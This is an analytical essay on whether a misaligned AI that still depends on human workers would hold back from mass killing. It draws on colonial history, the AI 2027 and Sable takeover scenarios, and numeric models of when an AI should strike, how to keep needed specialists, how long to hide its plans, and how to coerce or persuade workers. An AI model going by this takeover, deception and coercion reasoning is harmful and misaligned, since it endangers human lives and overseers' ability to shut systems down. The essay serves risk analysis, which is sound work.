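Much of this dispute is factual. Engineers could measure how long power plants run unattended, how long chips last under gentle use and how much computing power a robot needs, and they could test whether robots can make reliable copies of themselves. The answers will change as companies install more solar panels and robots. It is harder to test whether a much more intelligent AI could invent tiny machines that copy themselves. Such machines would remove most of the obstacles to an AI surviving without human workers, so people who expect them should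 say how much of their argument depends on them.

AIs could differ in how much risk they would accept. One might refuse to act if doing so had a 1 percent chance of destroying it, and another might accept a 50 percent chance. Better data on chips and power stations can't show which kind of AI people will build.

### When only some people die

The dispute so far has been about an AI with no people left. If a tenth or half of humanity died, billions of potential workers would remain, but the AI might still lose the particular people it needed.

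Suppose the AI depends on 20 teams of ten specialists. It needs all 20 teams, and each team needs at least eight members to do its job. Suppose also that each person has the same chance of dying, whatever happens to the others.

A ten-person team fails only if it loses three or more members. If 5 percent of people die, each team has a 98.8 percent chance of still being able to work, and the chance that all 20 teams can is 0.988^20, or about 79 percent.

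| Share of people who die | Chance that one team can still work | Chance that all 20 can |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 99 percent | 79 percent |
| 10 percent | 93 percent | 23 percent |
| 20 percent | 68 percent | 0.04 percent |
| 30 percent | 38 percent | About 1 in 220 million |

In this model, the AI could be in serious trouble long before it had killed most people. The risk also rises with the number of teams. With 1,000 indispensable teams instead of 20, a death rate of 5 percent would leave only about a 1 in 100,000 chance that all of them could still work.

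Deaths might also be concentrated in particular places, so that some teams lose everyone and others lose nobody. If each team has a 5 percent chance of being wiped out, the chance that all 20 survive falls to 36 percent. If each team has a 30 percent chance of being wiped out, the chance that all 20 survive rises from almost nothing to about 0.08 percent. Concentrated deaths are therefore worse for the AI when few people die and slightly better when many do.

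#### Reserves, guidance and retraining

The model is harsh because it assumes that nobody can fill in. Reserves, such as retired staff or workers with similar jobs elsewhere, would help a great deal. So would an AI that could guide less skilled people through a job, as Cotra imagines. The next table shows results with ten trained reserves for each team, with AI guidance that lets five people do the work of eight, and with both.

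| Assumption | Chance that all teams work if 30 percent die | If 50 percent die |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people, eight needed | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| Ten people, five needed with AI guidance | 38 percent | Under 0.01 percent |
| Twenty people, eight needed | 97 percent | 6 percent |
| Twenty people, five needed with AI guidance | Over 99 percent | 89 percent |

With both kinds of help, the AI would probably keep all its teams even if half of humanity died. If 90 percent died at random, it would have practically no chance of keeping them all, because a group of 20 would have two survivors on average.

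Whether the AI could retrain people depends on how much time it had. New grid operators need months of training, but a grid can fail within minutes if nobody balances supply and demand. Staff at chip factories would take much longer to replace, but losing them would be less urgent because the AI could use its stock of chips in the meantime.

The model includes everyone alive, whether or not they would come to work. After mass human death, survivors, including those listed as reserves, might leave the cities to find food, care for their families or refuse to help an AI they blamed for the deaths. The specialists would also need other people to supply food, medicine, transport and spare parts.

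Robots could replace some of the missing people. In their Asterisk debate, Lee told Cotra that an AI that needed only about a thousand humanlike bodies could get by with robots that broke down every week, because it could keep repairing or replacing them. He thought it would need tens of millions. At that scale, unreliable robots couldn't easily replace the workers who had died.

### How New York protected its grid operators

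An AI might also try to protect the people it needed, as some grid operators did with their staff during the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 the New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), which runs the state's power grid, moved 37 control room operators, managers and support staff into isolation at their workplaces until May. It was one of the first grid operators in the United States to do so, according to NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026).

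Daily Energy Insider's *In isolation, NYISO volunteers work to keep power running* describes two crews who lived at separate sites about 15 miles apart, worked 12-hour shifts, and stayed in their own trailers off duty. At any time, seven of them were running a grid that served nearly 20 million people.

Finding replacements quickly would have been hard. According to Greentech Media's *New York’s Coronavirus Threat Pushes Grid Operators to Work and Live in Isolation*, operators spend months learning software that updates tens of thousands of data points every six seconds. Many had run reactors on nuclear submarines or worked in air traffic control. In NYISO's *PODCAST Ep. 8*, Wes Yeomans, who was in charge of operations at NYISO, compared them to pilots, saying "the electric system can't run without electric operators."

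NYISO also had a backup. Northey and Iaconangelo (2020) reported that two local utilities, Consolidated Edison and National Grid, would help run the grid if both control rooms had infections at once. The first version of the team model leaves out this kind of reserve.

The crew also had some spare workers. Keeping seven people on duty around the clock takes 98 twelve-hour shifts a week, which 25 people could cover at four shifts each. If everyone could do every job, the crew of 37 could therefore have lost 12 people, about a third, and kept going. Managers and support staff probably couldn't easily replace operators, so the real margin was smaller. Still, the example suggests that some indispensable teams can lose more than the two members in ten that the model allows.

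The pandemic also gives reason to doubt the model's assumption that people drop out independently. In *Best practices for control centers to limit the spread of the coronavirus*, PJM, which runs the grid in parts of the mid-Atlantic and the Midwest, advised control centers to quarantine everyone who had worked a shift with an infected operator, so one infection could remove a whole shift. PJM also suggested that they consider a separate "dirty" control room where staff who had tested positive but had no symptoms could keep working.

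New York's experience suggests that a small team can be protected for about two months, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of losing one. COVID-19 killed a small share of the people it infected, and shops, fuel suppliers and repair companies kept operating around the isolated crews. An AI would also find it much harder to protect the chip industry than a few dozen grid operators, because the industry depends on the skills of thousands of people in several countries.

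### Acting early or waiting

If an AI killed most people while it still depended on them, its power, machines or supply chain might break down before it could take over the work. If it waited until it could manage alone, people might discover its plans and shut it down, or a rival AI with different goals might get ahead of it.

Suppose the AI has a 60 percent chance of breaking down if it acts now, and this risk halves each year as companies install more robots. Suppose also that people or a rival have a 10 percent chance of stopping it each year it waits. If it acts after one year, its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 percent. The table compares this with a case where the yearly chance of being stopped is 50 percent.

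| Years it waits | Chance of breakdown if it acts then | Chance of success if 10 percent are stopped each year | Chance of success if 50 percent are stopped each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 percent | 40 percent | 40 percent |
| 1 | 30 percent | 63 percent | 35 percent |
| 2 | 15 percent | 69 percent | 21 percent |
| 3 | 7.5 percent | 67 percent | 12 percent |
| 4 | 3.8 percent | 63 percent | 6 percent |

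In the first case, the AI does best by waiting two years. In the second, it does best by acting immediately, even though it is more likely to destroy itself than to succeed. An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon may therefore take a risk that an AI with time to wait would refuse, so its dependence on people restrains it less.

These numbers are invented, and the comparison leaves out other choices, such as trading with people or coercing them. It also treats a breakdown and a discovery as equally bad for the AI. For people, discovering the plan in time is far better, because a breakdown would come only after the AI had killed them.

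Waiting could also become more attractive as AI improves. An AI that expects robots to become widespread within a few years gains a lot from a short delay. If it expects this to take fifty years, Lee's median, it would have to hide its intentions for decades. With a 2 percent chance of discovery each year, it would have about a 36 percent chance of staying hidden for all fifty.

All of this assumes that the AI can estimate the risks. In a LessWrong discussion of the AI Impacts post *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, one reader argued that a system able to kill everyone in an instant would foresee such an obvious problem and would already have secured its independence. The same reader cautioned that current AI systems can do much better than people at some tasks and still fail in ways people never would.

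Another commenter worried more about a weaker system, which might play the part of a villainous AI without thinking through the consequences and gain enough control of computers and power supplies to do terrible damage. When it later needed maintenance, it would try to call the people who used to do it, but nobody would answer and the phones would no longer work.

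## What could an AI that still needs workers do instead?

A misaligned AI that expected to break down after mass human death could instead bargain with people, cooperate until robots could replace them, or take control of them and keep them working. It might also gain from a smaller disaster, if enough people survived to run the power stations and the survivors had to rely more on machines.

### Trade

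In his paper on self-sustaining AI, Yamakawa suggests that people could use their physical abilities as a bargaining chip. As long as AI systems need people to maintain their hardware, both sides have something to offer, and people might deliberately delay AI self-sufficiency to keep it that way. But he warns that if an AI system aims to keep itself running, a deliberate delay would obstruct it and could worsen the conflict. Yamakawa thinks AI systems might avoid this conflict by successfully promoting the technologies they lack, but people would then lose their bargaining chip.

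A commenter on Timothy Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, similarly suggested that governments could ban robots that do physical work only people can do now, partly so that computers would still need people to maintain them. The commenter recognized that other countries might build the robots anyway.

Only some workers would have this kind of bargaining power, because most people do no work that an AI would need. The crew of a power station could threaten to strike, but a strike would also cut off electricity to hospitals and homes, so they might not be willing to go through with it. If an AI needed only a few thousand people, it could pay them extremely well, and they might then have more to lose from a strike than the AI would.

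Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues that AI systems could have reasons to compromise even if they didn't need human labor. A takeover attempt is risky, and a powerful AI could probably get what it wanted with less risk and effort by making deals with weaker parties. By selling its work on an open market, it could become far richer than people. People would be easy to defeat, but they would pose so little threat that defeating them would hardly be worth the trouble. Barnett compares this to Jeff Bezos, who doesn't need to steal from minimum-wage workers to protect his power.

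Barnett also expects AI systems to want stable laws. If they took everything people owned, each would have to worry about other AI systems doing the same to it. He thinks a similar worry is one reason societies don't seize the savings of everyone over 80. Newer AI systems will also make older ones obsolete, so an AI might favor rules that protect those whose work has lost its value.

An example with invented numbers helps separate Barnett's argument from Yamakawa's. Suppose people and an AI are dividing wealth worth 100. While the AI needs people, a conflict would destroy a fifth of it, because many workers would die or stop working. Once robots can replace workers, a conflict would destroy much less, and the AI would be more likely to win.

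| | AI needs people | Robots can replace people |
|---|---|---|
| AI's chance of winning a conflict | 60 percent | 95 percent |
| Wealth left after a conflict | 80 | 95 |
| What the AI can expect from a conflict | 48 | About 90 |
| What people can expect from a conflict | 32 | About 5 |
| People's share in a deal that both sides prefer to conflict | 32 to 52 | About 5 to 10 |

In both cases, some deals would leave both sides better off than a conflict would, as Barnett argues. But the most that people could get from such a deal falls from 52 to about 10. An early deal also might not last. If the AI had agreed to take 60 and leave people 40, it would gain by breaking the deal once it could expect 90 from a conflict.

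Barnett argues that AI systems would have good reasons to uphold the law, which would benefit people. One critic replied that if AI systems were able to take over together, they could disempower people and share everything among themselves. Another argued that people would eventually have almost nothing to trade, and that mining their cities for raw materials would be worth more than their labor. Barnett doubts that AI systems would unite against everyone, though he is very worried about wars between them.

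He also points out that people can live on property and pensions after their labor loses its value, as retired people do now. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that ownership would keep people in control. A new economy can change what counts as capital. Before the industrial revolution, capital was mostly farmland, but afterward it also included factories and complex supply chains. A family could have kept all its land through that period and still lost much of its influence. Shares in today's companies might likewise matter less in an economy that AI systems had built.

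### Waiting

An AI could also behave well until it no longer needed people. This happens in the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and other forecasters. The leading American AI company discovers that its AI has been lying to researchers, but keeps going because China is only a few months behind. The government deploys the company's AI systems throughout the military and in policymaking, and the AI uses the race with China to argue for even wider use. It also helps the United States build robots quickly. Once there are enough robots, it releases a biological weapon that kills everyone.

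In *AI 2027*, waiting gets easier for the AI because people trust it more with every week that it doesn't betray them. By 2030 it is building factories and solar panels across prairies and icecaps. It works around people for about three months, until it finds them "too much of an impediment."

In this story, the AI's need for workers delays the killing but doesn't prevent it, because its goals stay the same. Each new robot reduces what the AI would lose if people died, until it would lose less than it expects to gain by killing them. People build many of the robots because robots are useful to them too. While it waits, the AI would look much like one that shares human goals.

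But waiting also gives people time to discover the plan. In the scenario's other ending, the United States combines its leading AI projects and brings in outside researchers. They switch to a design that lets them read the AI's reasoning, catch signs of misalignment, and build a system that does what its overseers want.

*AI 2027* says in its introduction that it aims to predict accurately, but that a story this concrete can depict only one of many possible futures. It gives a clear account of how an AI could wait, but isn't evidence that one would.

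### What happens once AI can do without people?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that an AI with no concern for people at all would kill them. Living things contain energy that the AI could use. If it surrounded the sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another, which could threaten the first.

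Soares uses horses to explain why an AI might stop trading with people. The number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the automobile, and those no longer needed for work survived because some people liked them. He thinks a capable enough AI would likewise stop trading with people once it could use the matter in their bodies to make a better trading partner.

In the discussion below the post, a commenter others call Paul thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to cause billions of deaths, but put the odds at "more like a 50% than a 99% chance." He guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. Keeping the Earth livable might delay its expansion by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more on preserving nature or honoring gods. An AI that cared about people even slightly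 might therefore spare them.

Paul thought other causes of mass death were more likely than indifference. AI systems at war with each other might take resources from people because gaining a few days could decide the outcome. A weak AI might carry out threats to make people back down, or kill them because it couldn't otherwise be sure they were harmless. An AI might also have goals that conflict with human survival, such as turning the Earth into a giant data center.

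Soares replied that his post was only about an AI with no concern for people, and that he didn't expect long fights over resources. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But he thought such an AI might create an improved version of humanity instead of keeping existing people, much as people who preserve nature might change it to suit their tastes.

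Another commenter first estimated that if a misaligned AI took over, there was a 50 percent chance it would kill more than 99 percent of people, including about a 33 percent chance it would kill everyone. The commenter later lowered the chance that more than 99 percent would die to about 20 percent, and put the chance that more than half would die at about 40 percent. These are personal judgments, and the commenter called them extremely rough.

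In Paul's account, a weak AI has the most to gain from killing people during a conflict, but it is also likely to need them most. A very powerful AI could manage without people but would gain little from killing them. If he is right, the greatest danger may come from an AI that is strong enough to start a war but not strong enough to win it easily. Its need for workers might restrain it, unless it thought it would lose the war by sparing people.

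### Control without killing

An AI could take over and keep people alive to work for it. In a debate with Lee, Cotra imagined a thousand workers with cameras and earpieces helping millions of robots. The workers would do only the tasks left over, as in today's nearly automated factories, where someone may only have to pick things up and put them down. Lee thought the AI would need tens of millions of people.

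An AI that has to recruit its workers could find a small workforce much more easily than a large one. Suppose it can persuade or coerce one in every thousand people it approaches. To find 1,000 workers, it would have to approach a million people, which it could do online. To find 10 million, it would have to approach 10 billion, more people than are alive. To get that many workers, it would need control over governments or employers who could order people to work.

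Forced workers may also run away or resist, as many men drafted for the silver mines of Potosí did. Cameras would make escape harder, but a worker who knew that an AI couldn't easily replace her could damage equipment or threaten to. A workforce of 1,000 would be easier to recruit than a larger one, but each worker could do more harm because she might be the only person at a remote mine or substation.

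#### How persuasive are AI systems?

An AI might need less force if it were good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who had strong reasons to persuade well, in four experiments that included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with an AI or a human persuader, which typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

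The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human persuader.

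The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote almost instant replies averaging 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against the AI that beat them. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of its persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also bad at noticing a persuader's false claims, which would help an AI that wanted to deceive them.

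AI also increased donations more than professional fundraisers did. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for fundraisers from a company that had raised money for the charity for years.

But the effects faded quickly. When the researchers followed up with participants from the first three experiments 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they could no longer detect an effect on a new decision to donate. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the effect in the real world may depend on how often people talk to AI. A worker with an earpiece would hear from the AI all day, so fading might be less of a problem.

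Still, the experiments are weak evidence that an AI could persuade people to run its power stations. The participants were paid volunteers, and nobody asked them to do hard or dangerous work. All the conversations were in writing, and an AI speaking through an earpiece couldn't deliver 294 words at once. People who believed an AI had taken over the world would also have a reason to distrust it that the participants lacked. The results apply better to an AI that recruits people who don't know whom they are working for, or one that persuades officials to give it more authority before any takeover.

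### Using a shortage of workers

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI called Sable that kills many people while it still needs others. Sable escapes its developer's control and spends months gathering money, computers and human helpers. In his review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains that Sable doesn't kill everyone at this stage because it couldn't survive if nobody maintained the data centers. Instead, it causes a worldwide illness that people can treat only with its help.

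Sable gains from the disaster. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, people devote every GPU in the world to running copies of Sable that look for treatments. After six months, a tenth of humanity has died, and the shortage of workers has ended all resistance to automation. Factories then start building humanoid robots to replace the dead. Sable eventually uses its computing power to make itself far more intelligent and no longer needs people.

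In the team model from the previous section, if a tenth of people died at random, there would be only a 23 percent chance that all 20 essential teams could still work. In the story, Sable avoids this problem because it can influence who gets treated, and so who survives.

The story depends much more on robots being available in time. Suppose the AI needs 30 million workers, a tenth of them die, and each robot can do the work of three people. It would then need a million robots to replace the dead. Making them would take more than 60 years at the 2025 rate of about 16,000 humanoids a year. At the 1.5 to 3 million a year that Denain and Rivière thought possible by the end of 2030, it would take four to eight months, if the robots were good enough and enough people were still well enough to run the factories.

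An AI that caused a labor shortage would also take a large risk, since people might trace the disaster back to it. Survivors might not replace the lost workers with machines, either. They could demand more for their work, close data centers to save electricity for hospitals, or blame AI even without proof.

Alexander, who helped with *AI 2027*, found the book's story unnecessarily dramatic. He thinks people would gradually hand control of the economy to AI because it made economic sense, even without a disaster. If he is right, a misaligned AI could get the robots and computing power it needed just by being useful, and killing people to create a labor shortage would gain it little.

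Yudkowsky and Soares describe a detailed scenario because some people find a danger more real when they can imagine a particular path to it, as they explain in *Why did you pick this setup?* on the If Anyone Builds It website. They don't offer the details as a forecast. They also describe a slower possibility, in which AI gradually spreads through the economy and people patch each problem as it appears. This mostly works until, on an ordinary day, AI systems become able to cut people out if they act together.

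### Losing influence without an attack

People could also lose their influence without any AI planning to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Voters and customers can demand what they want directly, but employers also need workers and governments need taxpayers, which gives both reasons to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. If AI does the work instead, those reasons weaken even if nobody wants to harm anyone.

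For more than a century, about 60 percent of US income has gone to workers. If companies replaced most workers with AI, much less money would go to households, and companies would have less reason to make what households want. Unions would lose leverage because employers could use AI during a strike. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits would have less need to listen to its citizens. Companies that refused to replace people might lose business to those that did, so a cautious employer couldn't easily stop the process alone.

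Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe outcome. In the mild one, people stay rich, perhaps through ownership or government payments, but have less and less say over what the economy does. In the severe one, people can't afford basic necessities because AI companies outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Some people might die without any AI having decided to kill them, and losing them might not hurt the economy much.

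Human influence could start to shrink before machines are ready to take over. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to invest less in human skills once they think AI will soon replace workers. If fewer people trained as electricians because they expected robots to do the job in ten years, the remaining electricians could charge more for a while. But power companies would also have a stronger reason to buy robots as soon as they worked.

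The argument is strongest for office work, which AI systems can already do in part. If Lee is right that people will remain essential in mines, substations and crawl spaces for decades, workers there will keep their leverage much longer. Governments could also tax AI companies and share the money, as the mild outcome allows. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence those governments, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

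They also compare this future with past oppressive societies, which they think eventually collapsed if basic human needs went unmet. Even the worst of those societies relied on people, which left people some influence. AI could remove this limit. But the limit acted slowly, since a ruler could starve or overwork a great many people before he lost power.

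## Where does the colonial comparison hold, and where does it fail?

Encomenderos and a misaligned AI that still needs workers both depend on labor that mass death would remove. Most of their other circumstances differ. Some of these differences would make the AI better able than the encomenderos to withstand mass death, and others would make it less able.

| Feature | Colonists | AI that still needs workers | Effect on the risk of mass death |
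|---|---|---|---|
| Did they choose the deaths? | They chose overwork, not epidemics | It would choose an attack, but perhaps not neglect | Lower, for an attack |
| Who could foresee the loss of workers? | Many colonists, once people were dying | Probably the AI, before it acted | Lower |
| One actor or many rivals? | Many rivals under a distant crown | Unknown | Lower with one AI, higher with many |
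| How far ahead did they plan? | Often only a few years | Unknown | Lower if it plans far ahead |
| Did substitute labor exist? | Yes, for those who could pay | Not yet on the scale needed | Lower, until robots can do the work |
| Could they survive without the workers? | Usually, on local food | Probably not, once the power fails | Lower |
| Could the weaker side shut them down? | Rarely | Yes, at least at first | Higher, if the AI sees people as a threat |

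The number of rows on each side says little, because one strong motive to kill could outweigh several reasons for caution.

### Choice and foresight

Colonists did not decide to bring smallpox across the Atlantic, and encomenderos could not keep it from the people who owed them tribute. An AI that needed human workers, by contrast, could call off an attack it was planning. For the same reason, a capable AI might also help people develop vaccines against diseases it had not caused, which nobody in the sixteenth century could have done.

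Colonial overwork is a closer parallel to unplanned deaths, such as those that might follow if AI companies outbid people for land and energy. The harm from each step might seem tolerable, as the harm from each year of gold mining did to the colonists who ran the mines on Hispaniola.

An AI could recognize the danger of losing its workers before any died, since people have already published the argument. It would find it harder to tell which workers it could do without, because its supply chain is long and much of the knowledge in it is unwritten. Colonists in Cuba and Mexico could look at what had happened on Hispaniola, but an AI that misjudged its dependence on humanity as a whole would have no earlier case to learn from and could not try again.

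### One planner or many rivals

Suppose that driving workers to death earns an employer 5 and destroys future labor worth 20. If ten employers share that loss equally, the one responsible loses only 2 and comes out 3 ahead. If all ten do the same, each gains 5 and loses 20. With three employers, each would lose nearly 7 from its own actions for a gain of 5, and would have a reason to stop. An employer who controlled all the workers would bear the whole loss of 20.

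Hispaniola's settlers were in roughly the same position as the ten rivals, since officials might give an encomendero's workers to someone else after he had rested them. A single far-sighted AI might therefore spare its workforce better than the encomenderos did.

The Spanish crown was also a single party with a long future, and it failed to protect the workers. It couldn't supervise settlers an ocean away, and it feared making the settlers too secure. A single AI might avoid this problem if it worked through copies of itself that shared its goals, but the copies would also share its mistakes. Friars inside colonial society, such as Montesinos and Las Casas, pressed the crown for protective laws, and an AI made up of identical copies might have no such critics.

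The parallel with the encomenderos is closer if there are several AIs. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* lists assumptions behind the comparison between AI and Cortés that might not hold, including that competing AIs will emerge and that some will foresee growing weaker relative to the others. Such an AI would have a short time horizon, like a colonist who expected to lose his grant.

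Competition among AIs might not protect people. European powers fought one another for colonies, but in 1900 six of them joined Japan and the United States to put down the Boxer Rebellion, a Chinese uprising against foreigners.

### Losing income or losing power

Colonists who lost their workers mostly became poorer, but an idle gold mine did its owner no physical harm. They could still eat, because the land grew maize and cassava and their cattle and pigs multiplied, and some could sail home. An AI without backup power would stop running if its power station stopped, so it has much more to lose than the colonists did and a stronger reason to be careful about losing workers.

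The history of the encomienda is no basis for estimating how many people could die before an AI lost the power grid it depends on. Tribute usually fell along with the number of people left to pay it, so an encomendero had years to adjust. A power grid may keep working through the loss of some of its staff and then fail within minutes.

Substitute labor would also be harder for an AI to get. A rich planter in Bahia could buy enslaved Africans, but an AI that depends on human workers could not yet buy enough useful robots at any price. Better robots could change that, perhaps faster than the colonies replaced their workers.

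### People as a threat

Indigenous people fled, revolted and sometimes killed their encomenderos, but most encomenderos still wanted them alive and obedient. People can cut an AI's electricity, delete its files or build a rival, so an AI pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to stop them.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* compares this to the Jesuits, who built elite schools and became confessors and tutors to kings because influence at court helped them defend and spread Catholic doctrine. An AI with a harmless-sounding goal might similarly come to see people as an obstacle. This possibility is the strongest reason to expect an AI to be more dangerous to its workers than the encomenderos were.

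The people who can most easily cut an AI's power include the staff of its power stations, and it could not remove that threat without losing their work. Its dependence on technicians would give much less protection to people who work for governments and rival developers, because the AI might see those organizations as a danger and have little use for most of their staff.

People might also have the authority to shut an AI down but be unable to use it. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* compares this with the OpenAI board's decision to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. More than 90 percent of the staff threatened to resign, and he was back within five days. An AI that ran hospitals, banks and armies could be just as hard to remove. Such an AI would have less reason to fear people, and so less reason to kill them, but it would also be harder to correct.

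### Colonies that wanted land

Many colonists in North America and Australia wanted Indigenous land more than Indigenous labor. *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (Wolfe, 2006) describes how settlers try to dissolve the societies already living on the land while building a new one in their place. Wolfe calls this a logic of elimination but distinguishes it from genocide, because settlers can also end a people's claim to land without killing them, for example by absorbing them into settler society.

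Patrick Wolfe, a historian and anthropologist, contrasted this with colonies that lived by exploiting Indigenous workers. Where settlers make no regular use of Indigenous labor, he wrote, "it is not the colonist but the native who is superfluous." Davies (2023), in *The World Turned Outside In*, explains that workers in an exploiting colony can hurt the colonists by withdrawing their labor, while settlers who don't regularly use that labor have nothing to fear from a strike.

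Wolfe also thought settlers had a decisive advantage in numbers, because new settlers kept arriving while the Indigenous population could not grow in the same way. A self-sufficient AI that could copy itself and build its own robots would have an extreme form of this advantage.

#### Does the distinction fit Australia?

Wolfe first developed the idea while writing about Australia, and it fits the southeast of the continent fairly well. From 1788 Britain sent convicts there, who supplied much of the colony's labor, and sheep farmers wanted land for pasture.

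The cattle stations of northern Australia fit less well. They relied on Aboriginal stockmen well into the twentieth century and often paid them little more than rations. In 1966 Gurindji workers walked off Wave Hill station over pay and conditions, and their protest became a campaign that won back some of their land. When equal-pay rules took effect soon afterward, many stations laid off Aboriginal workers, and helicopters and motorbikes took over much of the cattle herding. Within a few years, employers who had depended on Aboriginal labor for generations no longer needed most of it.

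Davies argues that the model is inadequate even for Australia. He also objects that many writers have reversed its order of causes. In Wolfe's original account, settlers eliminated Indigenous societies to get their land, but later accounts often treat elimination as the settlers' basic aim. The original order is more useful for thinking about AI, because an AI wouldn't need to hate people to eliminate them. It would be enough for the AI to want land or energy that people were using.

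Colonies that wanted land still needed workers. The British colonial theorist Edward Gibbon Wakefield thought their great problem was high wages, because settlers could get their own land and didn't need to work for anyone else. He advised governments to put an artificial price on land, so that poorer settlers would have to earn wages before they could buy any. Similarly, an AI that no longer needed people would still need machines to do the work people had done.

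### The Banda Islands, 1621

In the early seventeenth century, almost all the world's nutmeg and mace came from the Banda Islands, now part of Indonesia. The Jakarta Post's *New book offers new perspective on Banda massacre* (2024) recounts how the Dutch East India Company (VOC) tried to make the Bandanese sell their nutmeg only to it, and how they resisted. In 1621 the VOC's governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, conquered the islands.

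Historians commonly estimate that the population of the Banda Islands fell from about 15,000 to about 1,000. According to the Atlas of Mutual Heritage, most of the dead were people who had fled to the mountains and died of hunger and hardship. The Dutch tortured and executed 44 chiefs whom they suspected of plotting to assassinate Coen, and deported about 800 people to Batavia, now Jakarta. An unknown number escaped by boat, so the fall in population overstates the deaths. *Genocide in the Spice Islands* (2023), a chapter in a Cambridge history of genocide, treats the conquest as the destruction of a civilization.

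The VOC divided the nutmeg gardens into plots and gave them to Dutch planters. Jordan's *Spice Island Stew* describes how the company planned to provide each planter with rice at cost and with enslaved workers according to the size of his plot. The workers came from other Southeast Asian islands, India and possibly South Africa. The planters could sell their nutmeg only to the VOC, at low fixed prices.

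This case doesn't fit neatly on either side of Wolfe's distinction. The Dutch wanted the Bandanese off the land, as settlers in Australia wanted Aboriginal people off theirs, but they wanted the land for a crop that needed many workers. After eliminating the Bandanese, they exploited another population in their place.

Banda also counts against the idea that a single owner with a long future will look after its workforce. The VOC lasted almost two centuries and wanted nutmeg for as long as it could sell it, but it destroyed the population that grew the crop because the Bandanese stood in the way of its monopoly and it could get other workers. Expecting a long future gives an owner reason to protect its workers only if they are hard to replace or worth more to it than it would gain by removing them.

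The Dutch found some Bandanese hard to replace. *Slavery and cultural creativity in the Banda Islands* reports that the VOC brought several hundred of the exiles back from Batavia and spread them around the islands because they knew how to grow and process the spices. *Colonisation and Cultivation*, a study of nutmeg growing before and after the conquest, argues that production showed considerable continuity, contrary to the usual view that the VOC transformed it. If that is right, the new plantations owed a good deal to the people the Dutch had enslaved or driven out.

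This is the colonial case closest to an AI that kills most people but keeps the specialists it needs. The Dutch could survive a mistake, though, because a few bad harvests would have cost the VOC some profit while its ships and its headquarters in Batavia kept working. The depopulation also damaged the company's relations with other states in the region, according to *Spice War*, a history of the VOC's conflicts there. If an AI attacked one country, the others would probably look for ways to shut it down.

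### What kind of colony would an AI resemble?

An AI that still needed workers would depend on human labor, as the encomenderos did, but it would need a far smaller share of the population. An encomendero relied on most of the able-bodied people in his grant. If an AI needed 30 million workers, they would be less than 0.4 percent of a world population of 8 billion. The share would be higher if it included the people who supply those workers, but a great many people might still be superfluous to the AI, in Wolfe's sense, while it needed others.

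Banda therefore seems a better guide than Mexico to the years just before the AI becomes self-sufficient. The AI might exploit and protect people with rare skills while treating everyone else as an obstacle. In that case, a power engineer's usefulness would do little to protect a shopkeeper in another country.

A self-sufficient AI might resemble the settlers of southeastern Australia, especially if it wanted to cover large areas with factories and solar panels. But it might want much less. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, Portugal built fortified trading posts along the coasts of Africa and Asia, controlled the sea routes between them and forced much larger societies to grant it monopolies. It did not need to settle the land behind most of these posts. An AI that wanted only secure data centers and power plants could likewise control a few key sites and leave people elsewhere alone.

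Limited aims can grow, however. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* gives the example of the British East India Company, which began as a trading firm and came to command its own army, collect taxes and govern large parts of India. An AI that needed only a few power plants at first might need many more as it expanded.

### Objections to the comparison

A few colonial cases can't establish a general rule about AI. Kokotajlo (2020) concedes in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that his case studies are suggestive but prove nothing about AI. The same facts also support different lessons. After readers stressed the role of disease, Kokotajlo added a caveat that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories of the period.

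People who compare AI with conquest tend to choose famous conquests. Europeans gained little ground in Japan or China for centuries after they arrived. The Maya, who had no single emperor to capture, resisted much longer than the Aztecs. The Spanish did not take the last independent Maya kingdom until 1697.

The colonies in this comparison were connected, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent societies would. Settlers moved from Hispaniola to Cuba and from Cuba to Mexico, bringing the same diseases and the same kind of grant, and they answered to the same crown. The colonies are still useful for testing claims that something always happens. Potosí's silver boom, for example, disproves the claim that an industry must shrink when the people around it die.

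Some skeptics reject the comparison altogether. They argue that European conquerors wanted land and competed for it, while an AI system has no desire for territory, has no goals of its own, and produces nothing until somebody instructs it. In their view, the deadliest part of colonization was disease, which nobody intended, and the better parallel for AI is a bacterium that becomes resistant because people use antibiotics carelessly.

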